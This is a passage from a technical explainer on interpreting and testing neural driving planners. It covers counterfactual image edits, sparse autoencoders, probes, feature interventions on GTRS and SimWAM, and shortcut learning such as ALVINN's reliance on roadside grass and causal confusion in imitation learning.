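Keeping the car's past motion fixed makes these results more convincing. Human drivers have usually begun to brake by the time they are close to a red light, so a planner could learn to stop whenever the car is already slowing down, regardless of the light. Here the past motion stayed the same, so the change must have come from the image.

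The opposite edit, changing a red light to green, helps rule out the possibility that the planner brakes because of marks left by the editing software. Such marks should cause braking after this edit too, but in the example that Gagvani and colleagues show, the planner's path became longer instead.

These examples show that changing the light can change the plan, but not how reliably it does. An automatic system proposed edits for 1,000 scenes and produced 615 edited images. The edits included 193 lights changed from green to red, 95 from red to green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. Gagvani and colleagues don't report in what share of the 193 green-to-red scenes the planner stopped.

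### How a poor edit misleads

Gagvani and colleagues show three edits they consider failures. In the first, the software put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If the planned path changes after an edit like this, nobody can tell whether the sign, the warping or the missing cars caused the change.

Of the other two edits, one added a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. This is a useful control, since the plan should hardly change. The other added a clearly visible stop sign, and the planned path became only slightly shorter. The edit worked, so this may be evidence that the planner sometimes fails to respond to stop signs. Excluding such cases would make the planner look more responsive than it is, so investigators should judge the quality of an edit before they see the model's output.

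A poor edit can also hide a real effect. If the edit removes a car but leaves its shadow on the road, a planner that uses the dark edge under the car will still brake, and the car will seem to have no effect. Removing a stop sign but leaving the painted stop line could have the same result.

Generators such as the one in *STEEX* redraw the whole image, so they can also introduce small errors far from the intended change. *STEEX* reports such differences even when only one class was allowed to change. The edited image should therefore be compared with the generator's own copy of the unedited scene, not with the original photograph.

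### A test plan for one lane line

Suppose saliency maps for a steering network mark the left lane line in 80 of 100 frames. The hypothesis is that the network uses the line's position to steer.

1. Choose 100 frames from different drives before looking at any results. Neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical and shouldn't count separately. Include some frames in which the map did not mark the line.
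2. Move the line sideways by 10, 20 and 40 centimetres in both directions, and fill its old place with asphalt. On a flat road, a point *y* pixels below the horizon has to move by *y* × *s* / *Y* pixels, where *s* is the shift and *Y* the height of the camera. With a camera 1.5 metres high, a shift of 20 centimetres is 20 pixels for a point 150 pixels below the horizon, but only 4 pixels for a point 30 pixels below it.
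3. Make a control edit of equal area by moving a strip of plain asphalt with the same shape, at the same height in the image, by the same distances. If a fence or kerb runs parallel to the line, move that in a separate edit, because it is a rival explanation.
4. Cut out the line and put it back in the same place, using the same software. Any change in steering comes from the editing.
5. Move the whole road surface, with everything painted on it, by the same distances to get a scale.
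6. Ask someone who hasn't seen the steering outputs to reject bad edits.

The table shows made-up results for shifts to the right, as changes in 1/r in thousandths per metre.

| Shift | Whole road | Lane line | Asphalt strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (cut out and put back) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 cm | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 20 cm | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 40 cm | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

After subtracting the control strip's effect, shifting the line by 40 centimetres has (3.0 − 0.4) / 4.0, or 65%, of the effect of shifting the whole road. The effect also grows with the size of the shift, which would be unlikely if it came only from a disturbance caused by the editing. Shifts to the left should change the steering in the opposite direction. The investigator should report how many frames show this pattern as well as the average. If 80 of 100 do, the true share in similar frames is probably between 71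 and 87%.

The investigator should also write down beforehand what would refute the hypothesis. A reasonable rule is that the hypothesis fails if, at all three distances, moving the line changes the steering no more than moving the asphalt strip in most frames. This rule applies only if moving the whole road changes the steering, since otherwise the network may not be using the camera image or the edits may be too small. If the hypothesis fails, the next edit should move both lane lines together. If that clearly changes the steering, it would mean that the network uses lane lines but can steer by the right one alone.

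## Reading and changing the features inside the model

Editing an image can show that a lane line affects the steering, but not how the network turns the line into a steering command. Pomerleau could trace this process in ALVINN by printing a few thousand weights as pictures. A modern planner has many layers with hundreds of numbers each, and most of these numbers have no recognisable meaning on their own. Investigators therefore first rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of features that are easier to interpret. They then change one feature and check whether the driving changes.

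### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

A unit is one of the numbers in a layer. Roads contain more kinds of things than a layer has units, but any one image shows only a few of them. A network can therefore represent each thing by a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across many units, instead of reserving a unit for it. Researchers call this superposition. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses superposition to explain why almost every unit in a robot's control network is active almost all the time.

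Suppose a layer has only two units, and training has produced three directions: (0.8, 0.6) for a lane line, (0.8, −0.6) for brake lights and (−1, 0) for a kerb. The first unit rises for both lane lines and brake lights, so the images in which it is highest will be a puzzling mixture. The two units together separate lane lines from brake lights, since a lane line with strength 5 gives (4, 3) and brake lights with strength 5 give (4, −3).

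### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions from recorded activity, without any labels. Its encoder gives every feature a score. A selection step keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its remaining score and adds up the results:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*ₑ*x*, *k*))

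*x̂* = *W*ₔ*z*

Here *x* is the layer's activity, *z* is the list of feature scores and *x̂* is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Training adjusts the encoder weights *W*ₑ and decoder weights *W*ₔ to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*.

In the example with two units, let the activity be (4.2, −2.9) and *k* be 1. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions.

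| Feature | Direction | Score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.62 | 0 |
| Brake lights | (0.8, −0.6) | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Kerb | (−1, 0) | −4.20 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5.10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4.08, −3.06). The squared reconstruction error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04, or about 0.15% of the activity's squared length. The autoencoder has replaced two ambiguous numbers with one that is easy to interpret, a brake-light strength of 5.1. But if a lane line and brake lights are both present with strength 5, the activity is (8, 0) and the two features tie. Keeping only one of them leaves an error of 36% of the squared length, so *k* must be large enough to cover the features that usually occur together.

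People still have to name the features, usually by looking at the images in which each one is strongest. Training doesn't guarantee that a feature has a meaning a person would recognise. The names also don't carry over between models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that autoencoders trained on separate models each have their own feature space, so feature 137 in one model doesn't correspond to feature 137 in another.

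The two main studies of driving planners used small autoencoders. Gagvani and colleagues used 384 features for a layer of 384 numbers, with 24 active at a time. Motzkus and Bernhard used 256 features, with 64 active, and recommend a layer of about 256 numbers. They found that larger autoencoders spread the car's speed and acceleration over more features, and feared that larger autoencoders would memorise individual recordings. That worry is reasonable, but an autoencoder with no more features than the layer has units can't fully undo superposition, so some of its features are probably still mixtures.

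### Linear probes

An investigator who already knows what to look for can use a linear probe instead. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes the recipe: run recorded images through the model, store a layer's activity for each, pair it with a label, and fit a linear function. For the distance to the car ahead, the probe would be

distance ≈ *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

If the probe works on new drives, the layer contains the distance in a form that is easy to read out. Motzkus and Bernhard kept entire recordings out of their probes' training to test the probes on new drives.

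A failed probe is harder to interpret. The activity of every layer for thousands of images takes so much storage that investigators often compress it before probing. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that this discards information, so the quantity the probe failed to find may have been in the model but lost in compression.

A successful probe can mislead too, because it may detect something that is only correlated with the label. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to activity from a model called SimWAM. Probes on a middle layer distinguished stationary from moving cars with about 84% accuracy, averaged across the two classes. But SimWAM receives only one camera image at a time, and a still image contains hardly any information about motion.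 The probes probably relied on other cues, such as whether a car was at the kerb.

An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes probing, which tests whether someone can predict a quantity from the model's activity, from steering, which tests whether changing the activity changes the action. An investigator can test whether the model uses what a probe found by removing the part of the activity that lies along the probe's direction, running the rest of the model again, and checking whether the action changes.

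### Four groups of features in a one-camera planner

Gagvani and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of the four transformer blocks in their trajectory scorer. They concentrated on the last block, just before the planner generates its 50 paths. They recorded which features were active in each of 106,360 validation scenes and left out those active in fewer than 0.5% or more than half of the scenes. They then linked any two features that tended to be active in the same scenes (with a correlation of at least 0.35), which produced four groups. The table describes the 50 scenes in which each group was most active. Speed and braking are given in standard deviations from the average scene.

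| Features in group | Typical scene | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Slow or stopped, route straight on | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| 36 | Slow, route to the left | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| 34 | Fast, route straight on | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| 27 | Slow, route to the right | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The groups don't depend much on the details of the method. The four main groups remained at a stricter threshold of 0.40, and a different grouping method put 94.3% of the features in the same groups as before. At a looser threshold of 0.20, however, 238 features merged into one group.

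When Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active group, the group matched the route instruction (straight, left or right) in 98.3% of scenes. The planner receives the route instruction and the car's recent speed as inputs, so this result shows that the instruction is still present at the end of the network and that the autoencoder separates it cleanly. It doesn't show that any feature represents something in the image, although the image does account for part of the variation in the features. Most scenes are also straight driving. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight routes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that always answering "straight" would have been correct in roughly 78 to 89% of scenes.

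Changing the features gives better evidence. Gagvani and colleagues took the 64 scenes in which a feature was most active, strengthened that feature in three steps while leaving the other features unchanged, and passed the decoded result to the rest of the planner. Some features had very consistent effects. For example, strengthening feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations at the highest setting.

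Feature 137 belongs to the group for fast straight driving, whose typical scenes involve slightly less braking than average, so anyone going by its name would have predicted the wrong effect. In hindsight, a feature for high speed might well make a planner brake. Such mismatches were common. Gagvani and colleagues checked whether each feature's usual association with the path's curvature had the same sign as its effect on curvature when strengthened. The signs matched for only 40.3% of 270 features, less than the 50% expected by chance. For sideways displacement, they matched for 59.7%.

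Gagvani and colleagues tested whether features that respond to images also control braking. They measured how much each feature changed when they edited an image to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or pedestrian. They also measured how much the planner's braking changed when they strengthened the feature directly and left the image unedited. If the planner brakes for a red light because certain features rise, strengthening those features should also increase braking. The two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the image accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Knowing that a feature rises at a red light therefore barely helps predict how strengthening it will affect braking.

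These experiments prove that some directions in the last block influence the plan, but they are weaker evidence that the planner relies on those directions in ordinary driving. Strengthening a feature in scenes where it is already at its most active may push it beyond any value it normally reaches. Removing the feature would better test whether the planner needs it, but Gagvani and colleagues tested only increases.

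The researchers also tested whether the features are useful in practice. The planner often generates a good path but chooses a worse one, so they trained a small extra network (an adapter) to predict the scoring error for each path from the autoencoder's features. With the adapter, the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's fell by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres from a base of 1.40 metres.

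Most of that gain doesn't depend on the autoencoder. An adapter that received the layer's original activity reduced the error by 2.74%. Another, with an encoder of the same size that started from random weights, reduced it by 2.86%. The sparse features therefore added only about one centimetre. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether a car with the adapter would drive better.

### Removing three features from a planner

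Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS, the planner with separate outputs for criteria such as collisions and traffic lights. They placed the autoencoder directly before these outputs and used circuit analysis to find out which features affect which output. A circuit, in this sense, is a small set of internal parts that together produce a particular behaviour. The analysis has four steps:

1. Estimate every feature's influence on every output at once, by multiplying the output's gradient for the feature by the feature's distance from its average value. If a feature is at 2.0, its average is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimate is 0.3.
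2. For the most promising features, check the estimate by setting the feature to its average and running the outputs again. The real change may be 0.1 rather than 0.3, because the gradient holds only for small changes.
3. Drop links that are weak compared with the strongest link to the same output.
4. Calculate how far each feature's influence is concentrated on one output.

The first step is necessary because testing every feature separately would take too long. The finished circuit has only one layer of links, from features to outputs, so it doesn't show how edges in the image produced the features.

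It can still distinguish what is present in a scene from what influences the planner's choice. In one example, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but lowered the score of the path the planner chose, which went straight on. Someone who looked only at the most active features might have concluded that the planner was following the yellow markings.

Motzkus and Bernhard then looked for harmful features. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. The researchers set all three to zero in every scene and measured how well the model drove on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings.

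| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Sufficient time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The original planner, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524, so the modified planner outperformed it as well as the version that the autoencoder had made worse. This is the most useful intervention of the three studies because it changed the result on a whole benchmark without retraining the planner.

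The experiment proves that the three features affect which path GTRS chooses, but it is much less certain whether they represent a mistake that GTRS had learned. Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what feature 177 responds to, so nobody can check whether it stands for a misleading cue, such as a fence or a shadow. The gain also came with a 16% fall in progress. A car that covers less ground in four seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, so a planner that simply preferred slower paths might have gained some of the same points, which would have been easy to test.

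The choice of autoencoder also affects the score. With no features removed, the five standard versions that Motzkus and Bernhard tried on GTRS scored between 0.418 and 0.552, a spread of 0.134, which is larger than the gain of 0.096 from removing the three features. The version that scored 0.552 beat the original planner without any features removed, although it reconstructed slightly less accurately than the version they chose. Small reconstruction errors can evidently help or harm this planner, so part of the gain may have little to do with what the three features mean. Removing random sets of three features that are as active as these would show how much.

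Motzkus and Bernhard report scores for NAVSIM's evaluation set but don't state which scenes they used to choose the features. If some of those scenes were also in the evaluation set, the result may be too good, because some features will look harmful in a particular set of scenes by chance. Choosing the features on one set of drives and then scoring that choice, unchanged, once on another would avoid this problem.

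Motzkus and Bernhard overstate the result by describing it as improved closed-loop behaviour. NAVSIM moves a simulated car along a planned four-second path, but the movement doesn't change the camera images and the planner can't revise its plan.

### Blocks of directions in driving world models

Some visual concepts may need more than one direction. A car ahead can be near or far, and seen from behind or from the side. A sparse autoencoder may split these cases into separate features, each with a fixed direction and a variable strength. A block dictionary instead groups several directions into a block. If a block's four coefficients are (3, 4, 0, 0) in one image and (5, 0, 0, 0) in another, its strength is 5 in both, but it points in different directions. The strength could indicate that a car is present, and the direction could indicate which way the car faces.

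Tao and colleagues compared seven dictionaries, of both kinds, on three driving world models (DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM), networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop and to plan a path. They recorded activity from three layers of each model. Their own dictionary has 1,024 blocks of four directions and uses 64 blocks for each visual token. A block can also contribute to neighbouring tokens, because a road covers many of them. After choosing the blocks, the method checks the reconstruction error and corrects the choice once.

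On the larger of two training sets, this dictionary reconstructed 75% of the variation in activity, compared with 68% for a standard sparse autoencoder. The comparison favours blocks because 64 blocks contain 256 adjustable numbers, four times as many as 64 single features.

Good reconstruction doesn't mean that a block has a recognisable meaning, so Tao and colleagues also compared the blocks with 300 labelled front-camera images from 50 drives. Software produced the labels from map data and object detectors. For each concept, such as "car", the team used 232 of the images to find the one block or feature that best marked the right area, then tested it on 66 others. The measure was the F1 score,

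F1 = 2 × *TP* / (2 × *TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the area marked correctly, *FP* the area marked wrongly and *FN* the area missed. A block that covers 60 of a car's 100 squares and 20 squares of background scores 120 / (120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67. The table gives the average scores of the four block dictionaries for two of the models, both of which have 30 layers.

| Concept | DriveWAM, layers 7 / 15 / 23 | SimWAM, layers 7 / 15 / 23 |
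|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Cars | 0.36 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 0.39 / 0.32 |
| Trucks and buses | 0.26 / 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.27 / 0.24 / 0.19 |

Single blocks marked the road best in the earliest layer tested, although in SimWAM the difference between layers 7 and 15 was tiny. Cars were slightly easier to find in the middle layer. With the sparse autoencoders, the layers ranked in the same order for the road, but the scores were lower. The road may be easier to find in an earlier layer than cars are because its extent follows fairly directly from edges and surfaces, while recognising a car takes more processing.

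However, the road scores need to be compared with those of a fixed mask over the lower middle of the image, which might also do well because the road nearly always fills that area. But when Tao and colleagues sent each block's contributions to the wrong neighbouring tokens, the average road score fell from 0.67 to 0.51, so the exact placement matters.

The score of only about 0.05 for traffic lights doesn't show that the models ignore them. DriveWAM divides the image into 8 rows of 14 tokens. If the grid covers the full image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each token covers about 137 by 135 pixels. A traffic light 30 pixels wide and 70 high fills about 11% of that area, so even a block that marked exactly the right token would score only 0.20. The test also included just 10 images with traffic lights. For every concept, it used only images that contained the object, so it can't reveal false alarms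 in images without it.

### Two avoided collisions

Tao and colleagues also edited blocks in scenes where a model's plan led to a simulated collision, meaning that the planned path ran into a vehicle's recorded position. They used the labelled images to shortlist blocks associated with cars or roads.

In the first of two main cases, SimWAM's plan ran into a box truck. The team added a direction within block 460 of layer 15, the best block for marking cars. The car then avoided the truck, reaching the same point about half a second later with almost no sideways movement. In the second case, the team removed the contribution of block 952 in layer 7, the third-best block for marking the road. The car slowed, shifted by up to 31 centimetres and passed a delivery truck safely. Both edits worked in three runs with different random noise.

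The first edit was 10.3 times the size of the layer's original activity, and the second was 2.5 times. Removing one block can change the activity by more than its total size because the blocks partly cancel. If one block contributes 25 and the others −15, the total is 10, and removing the first block changes it by 25. If the first edit is at right angles to the original activity, the original makes up less than 1% of the squared size of the result. SimWAM has probably never processed activity like that in training, so its response may be weak evidence of how it behaves in normal driving.

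Three random directions within block 460 all failed to prevent the collision, so a large disturbance in that block isn't enough. Tao and colleagues had fitted the successful direction on another scene to slow the car down without moving it sideways, and it also worked when they applied it only outside the truck. The experiment therefore proves that a block associated with cars contains a direction that slows SimWAM's plan. Tao and colleagues are inclined to think the original plan failed because the model represented the truck too weakly, but the experiment doesn't prove this.

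The check is less favourable for block 952, because one of three random changes also prevented the collision. Removing the block only around the truck, or only elsewhere, did not prevent it.

The blocks' natural activity is better evidence of what they represent, because measuring it involves no edit and so avoids the size problem. In 122 other scenes, block 460 was more active when vehicles covered more of the lane ahead, and block 952 was more active when the lane was clear. Their correlations with lane clearance were −0.69 and 0.64, which shrank to −0.30 and 0.45 after adjusting for differences between recordings and for the areas of road, lanes and vehicles in the image. These correlations can't show that the plan depends on either block.

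The two cases come from a set of 16 that Tao and colleagues selected from about 75,000 scenes per model because the plans led to clear collisions. They then searched for an edit that worked in each case. In the runs used for this search, 15 of the 16 edits prevented the collision. Eleven prevented it in all three runs with different noise, and only 6 of those also passed every check, including checks for staying on the road and driving comfortably. Four of the edits to a second model, DriveLaW-Act, prevented the collision every time but never passed all the checks.

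These figures show that suitable edits often exist. Showing that an edit would make a car safer would require testing it unchanged on thousands of other scenes, including those where the original plan was fine. An edit that makes the car slow down for a truck might also make it slow down on an empty motorway. As in the GTRS study, each test covered a single four-second plan without replanning, and the other vehicles didn't react.

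### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, such as Alpamayo or AutoVLA, combines images and text in a language model and outputs actions. Some of these models also write out their reasons, but this text is a poor guide to the features the model uses to plan its path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons into two driving models, such as arguments for emergency braking and for rapid acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had the camera images or the car's recent motion. In Alpamayo-1.5, the inserted reasons had no measurable effect in any setting.

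Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and compared Alpamayo 1's activity before and after, layer by layer. The model has a vision encoder, a language model and a "trajectory expert" that produces the path. In the language model, removing an object hardly changed the activity up to layer 15 of 36. In later layers, removing a bus changed it clearly, removing a truck changed it a little, and removing a car hardly changed it at all. At the last token before the trajectory expert, the typical difference was tiny, but the expert amplified it about a hundredfold.

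One of these measurements looks faulty. Panda and colleagues measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when two sets of activity point in the same direction and can't be negative. For the vision encoder, they report values of about −0.0000001 and attribute the negative sign to the smooth inpainting. Negative values that small are almost certainly rounding errors. If so, the recorded activity was the same with and without the object, even at the patches where a bus had been. The team may have recorded the wrong activity, so someone should repeat the measurement before relying on the layer-by-layer results.

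Panda and colleagues also sorted the removals by whether the change at the last token and the change in the path's accuracy were above or below their medians. Both changes were high in 33% of cases and both were low in 33%. Only the token change was high in 17%, and only the path change was high in the other 17%. They conclude that some objects influence the path by a route that bypasses the last token. This is possible, but two unrelated quantities split at their medians would put 25% of cases in each group, so the token and the path are only loosely connected overall. Random variation could explain part of this looseness, because Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random. Across three runs, only 40% of the objects that ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed there.

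Finally, Panda and colleagues tried to read object names from the activity with the "logit lens", which converts a layer's activity into probabilities for words as if it were the language model's final output. Removing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and removing a bus made its name more likely. They conclude that Alpamayo 1 doesn't represent object identity as a word-like concept at any layer, and that its visual tokens encode the geometry and relations of the scene.

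The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. The logit lens can find only information stored in the same form as the model's output words. It would miss a "bus" direction stored in another form, which a linear probe trained on labelled buses might find. Word-based methods can work in models of this type. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used one to find directions for concepts such as speed in robot models, and strengthening these directions changed how the robots behaved. Panda and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among their tools but report no results from one, so it remains unknown whether Alpamayo 1 has a separate feature for a bus, a kerb or a lane line.

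## Telling the cause of a driving decision from what merely accompanies it

Editing an image or removing an internal feature can show that a cue changes a model's output, but not that the model should use that cue. If a network steers by a fence, both kinds of experiment will confirm that the fence causes its steering. But the human driver in the recordings was following the lane and would have steered the same way without the fence. A cue like this is a shortcut. It predicts the right action in the training data without causing it, so it fails when conditions change.

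Good imitation scores don't rule out shortcuts. Engineers usually test a model on recordings held back from training, and these tend to come from the same roads, cars and drivers. If the fence ran beside the lane in the training recordings, it probably does in the test recordings too, and a network that follows the fence will score well.

### ALVINN and the grass beside the highway

Pomerleau had this problem with ALVINN on a four-lane divided highway. He trained each network on less than two miles of road, and this stretch had grass on the left throughout. In the preprocessed image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle and the more the vehicle had to turn right, so the triangle's size was a good guide to the steering. Pictures of the weights show that the network relied heavily on the upper corners of the image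 and largely ignored the middle and bottom.

Pomerleau called this the transitory feature problem, because it appears when something briefly changes at the edge of the image. On 32 test images with a guardrail on the left, the network's average steering error was more than twice its average for all 180 test images. On the road, the network drove about four miles on a stretch with no guardrails and little traffic. When other vehicles appeared, it often swerved slightly towards or away from them, depending on how bright they were against the background. Then it reached a bridge where concrete barriers replaced the grass, and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

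Castelvecchi (2016), *Can we open the black box of AI?*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*, probably describes the same incident. In its version, Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time and discovered only after many tests with different images that the network had been following the grassy roadside. The article sets the drive on city streets, but Pomerleau's own description from the early 1990s sets it on a highway and is more likely to be right.

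Training on a longer stretch of road might not have helped. Suppose that steering by the lane lines gives an error of 1 on every image, while steering by the grass gives an error of 0.8 on 99 images out of 100 and 10 on the one image from a bridge. Steering by the grass then has the lower average error, 0.89, so training would still lead the model to rely on the grass, even though the recordings include a bridge.

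Pomerleau first tried a standard remedy, adding random noise to every pixel during training. This made the steering worse, especially on the guardrail images. The noise hid the thin lane lines but not the large patch of grass, so the network depended on the grass even more. He then developed "structured noise", which imitates the way real objects appear and disappear:

1. The software alters about three in four of the images it presents during training. The rest stay clean, so that the network also learns to handle normal scenes.
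2. In each image to be altered, it picks a starting pixel at random, with a preference for the upper corners.
3. If the pixel belongs to a uniform patch about the size of a real feature, the software usually gives the whole patch a new, random brightness.
4. Otherwise, it usually adds a new patch of random brightness around the starting pixel *s*. The patch includes each pixel *i* for which

α × |*wᵢ* − *wₛ*| + (1 − α) × distance(*i*, *s*) < *T*

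Here *wᵢ* and *wₛ* are the two pixels' weights to a randomly chosen hidden unit, α is between 0.1 and 0.3, and *T* limits the patch's size. The first term makes the patch resemble a shape the hidden unit responds to, so the patch disturbs the network as much as possible for its size, and the second term keeps the patch compact.

After this training, the network steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the whole test set. Its weights in the upper corners were small, and it mainly detected the line at the left edge of the lane. It crossed the bridge on the 21.2-mile drive mentioned earlier, which ended when the network couldn't handle a change in the road's width. The evidence includes only two drives on one highway, but the weights, the test images and the road test agree, which makes this one of the best-documented repairs of a shortcut. But it worked because Pomerleau already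 knew that the edges of the image were unreliable. Training that targets the corners in the same way could harm a model that has to brake for pedestrians, who often enter the image from the side.

Engineers can also create shortcuts. When Pomerleau shifted training images to simulate a vehicle off the centre of the road, one side of each image had no data. His first method filled the gap by smearing nearby pixels sideways. The length of the smear depended on the shift, and so did the correct steering, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which real camera images don't contain. When he instead filled the gap along lines parallel to the road, the error on 100 real images fell by 37%. More than 25 years later, NVIDIA's team found a similar problem with PilotNet's warped images.

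### The brake light on the dashboard

A shortcut is harder to detect when the driver's own actions produce the cue than when the cue, like grass outside the car, doesn't depend on how the car drives. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera inside a car shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images may learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to use the road, and drives better despite having less information.

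The example is a thought experiment, but arithmetic shows why such a network would score well. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the light in each image shows whether the driver was braking one image earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first image of each stop, when the light is still off, and on the first image after it, when the light is still on. It is right on the other 598 of 600 images, or 99.7%. But when the network drives, it never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

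De Haan and colleagues express the difference between a cue and a cause with two probabilities:

*p*(brake | light on) and *p*(brake | do(light on))

The first probability is the share of images with the light on in which the driver brakes, 29 out of 30 in the example. The second is the share in which the driver brakes when someone switches the light on at random moments, whatever the driver is doing. That share is only 5%, the same as in any other images. A model needs the second probability once it controls the car, but ordinary recordings directly provide only the first.

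To see whether real networks make this mistake, de Haan and colleagues used two simple control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. Some networks received only the normal input, while others also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both kinds had almost no error on held-out examples. The networks that received the previous action either needed many more examples to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network that received the previous action played worse even though it had lower error on held-out examples.

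De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *GTA V* with two networks, only one of which received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's driving better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion, their term for mistaking a correlate of the expert's action for its cause. The collision figures are too variable to show much, and compounding errors could also explain the result, because the car's recent path soon becomes unlike any in its training data.

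Researchers disagree about which explanation is right. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributed the problem to this kind of drift rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations overlap, because drift often separates the cue from the cause. But an investigator can partly distinguish them by changing only the suspected cue in a familiar scene. If the network then makes a serious mistake, drift can't be the whole explanation.

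### Finding the cause by letting the model drive

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose starts by describing each situation with a list of separate factors, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong. They train a single network to act on any selection of these factors, by hiding a random selection in each training example:

action = *f*(*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*)

*X* is the list of factors, and *G* is a mask with a 1 for each visible factor and a 0 for each hidden one. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each factor by its entry in the mask. When the brake light is hidden, for instance, the network has to base its decision on the remaining factors.

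The program then tries different masks in the game and records the total reward. With 30 factors there are more than a billion masks, so it can't try them all. Instead, it treats each factor as raising or lowering the reward by a fixed amount, estimates these amounts from the games so far, and more often tries masks that keep the factors that raise the reward. Alternatively, an expert can say what to do in the situations where the program's actions differ most from mask to mask.

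In the two control tasks, this method found the correct causes after a few dozen attempts. On Hopper, a rival method that trains the network to behave like the expert needed about 1,500 attempts. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert for the right action in situations the network has reached, needed tens of thousands of queries on Hopper. In all three games, choosing masks by reward clearly improved play, but asking the expert didn't work.

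The method depends on having separate factors. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's factors with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when masks were chosen by reward, and from −140 to −165 when they were chosen by querying an expert. In a camera image, brake lights, road and pedestrians share the same pixel grid, so separating them is a hard problem in itself. The researchers also added the misleading cues in their tests on purpose. Trying out masks means letting some very bad models drive, which is only acceptable in a simulator.

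### Cars that stay stopped

Speed can cause the same problem as the brake light. A car that records ten images a second collects about 300 while waiting 30 seconds at a red light, and in nearly all of them the right action is to stay put. A network that receives the car's speed can learn to stay stopped whenever the speed is zero. If it does, the car won't move when the light turns green.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. They trained networks in the CARLA simulator to imitate a program that drove with full knowledge of the scene, then tested the networks in closed loop. They report that a larger share of drives failed because the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds when the networks had more training data.

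The breakdown of failures suggests that the growth was less general than this implies. The table gives the share of drives that ran out of time in a town without traffic, averaged over three runs. A drive can run out of time because the car stops and never restarts.

| Test conditions | 10 hours of training data | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same town, same weather | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Same town, new weather | 1.3% | 1.3% |
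| New town, same weather | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The network trained on 100 hours of driving got stuck much more often than the one trained on 10 hours only when both the town and the weather were new. Perhaps the network relies on its speed when the images are too unfamiliar to guide it. Greater caution alone doesn't explain the increase, because the network trained on 100 hours also drove through more red lights in these conditions, 78% compared with 64% for the one trained on 10 hours.

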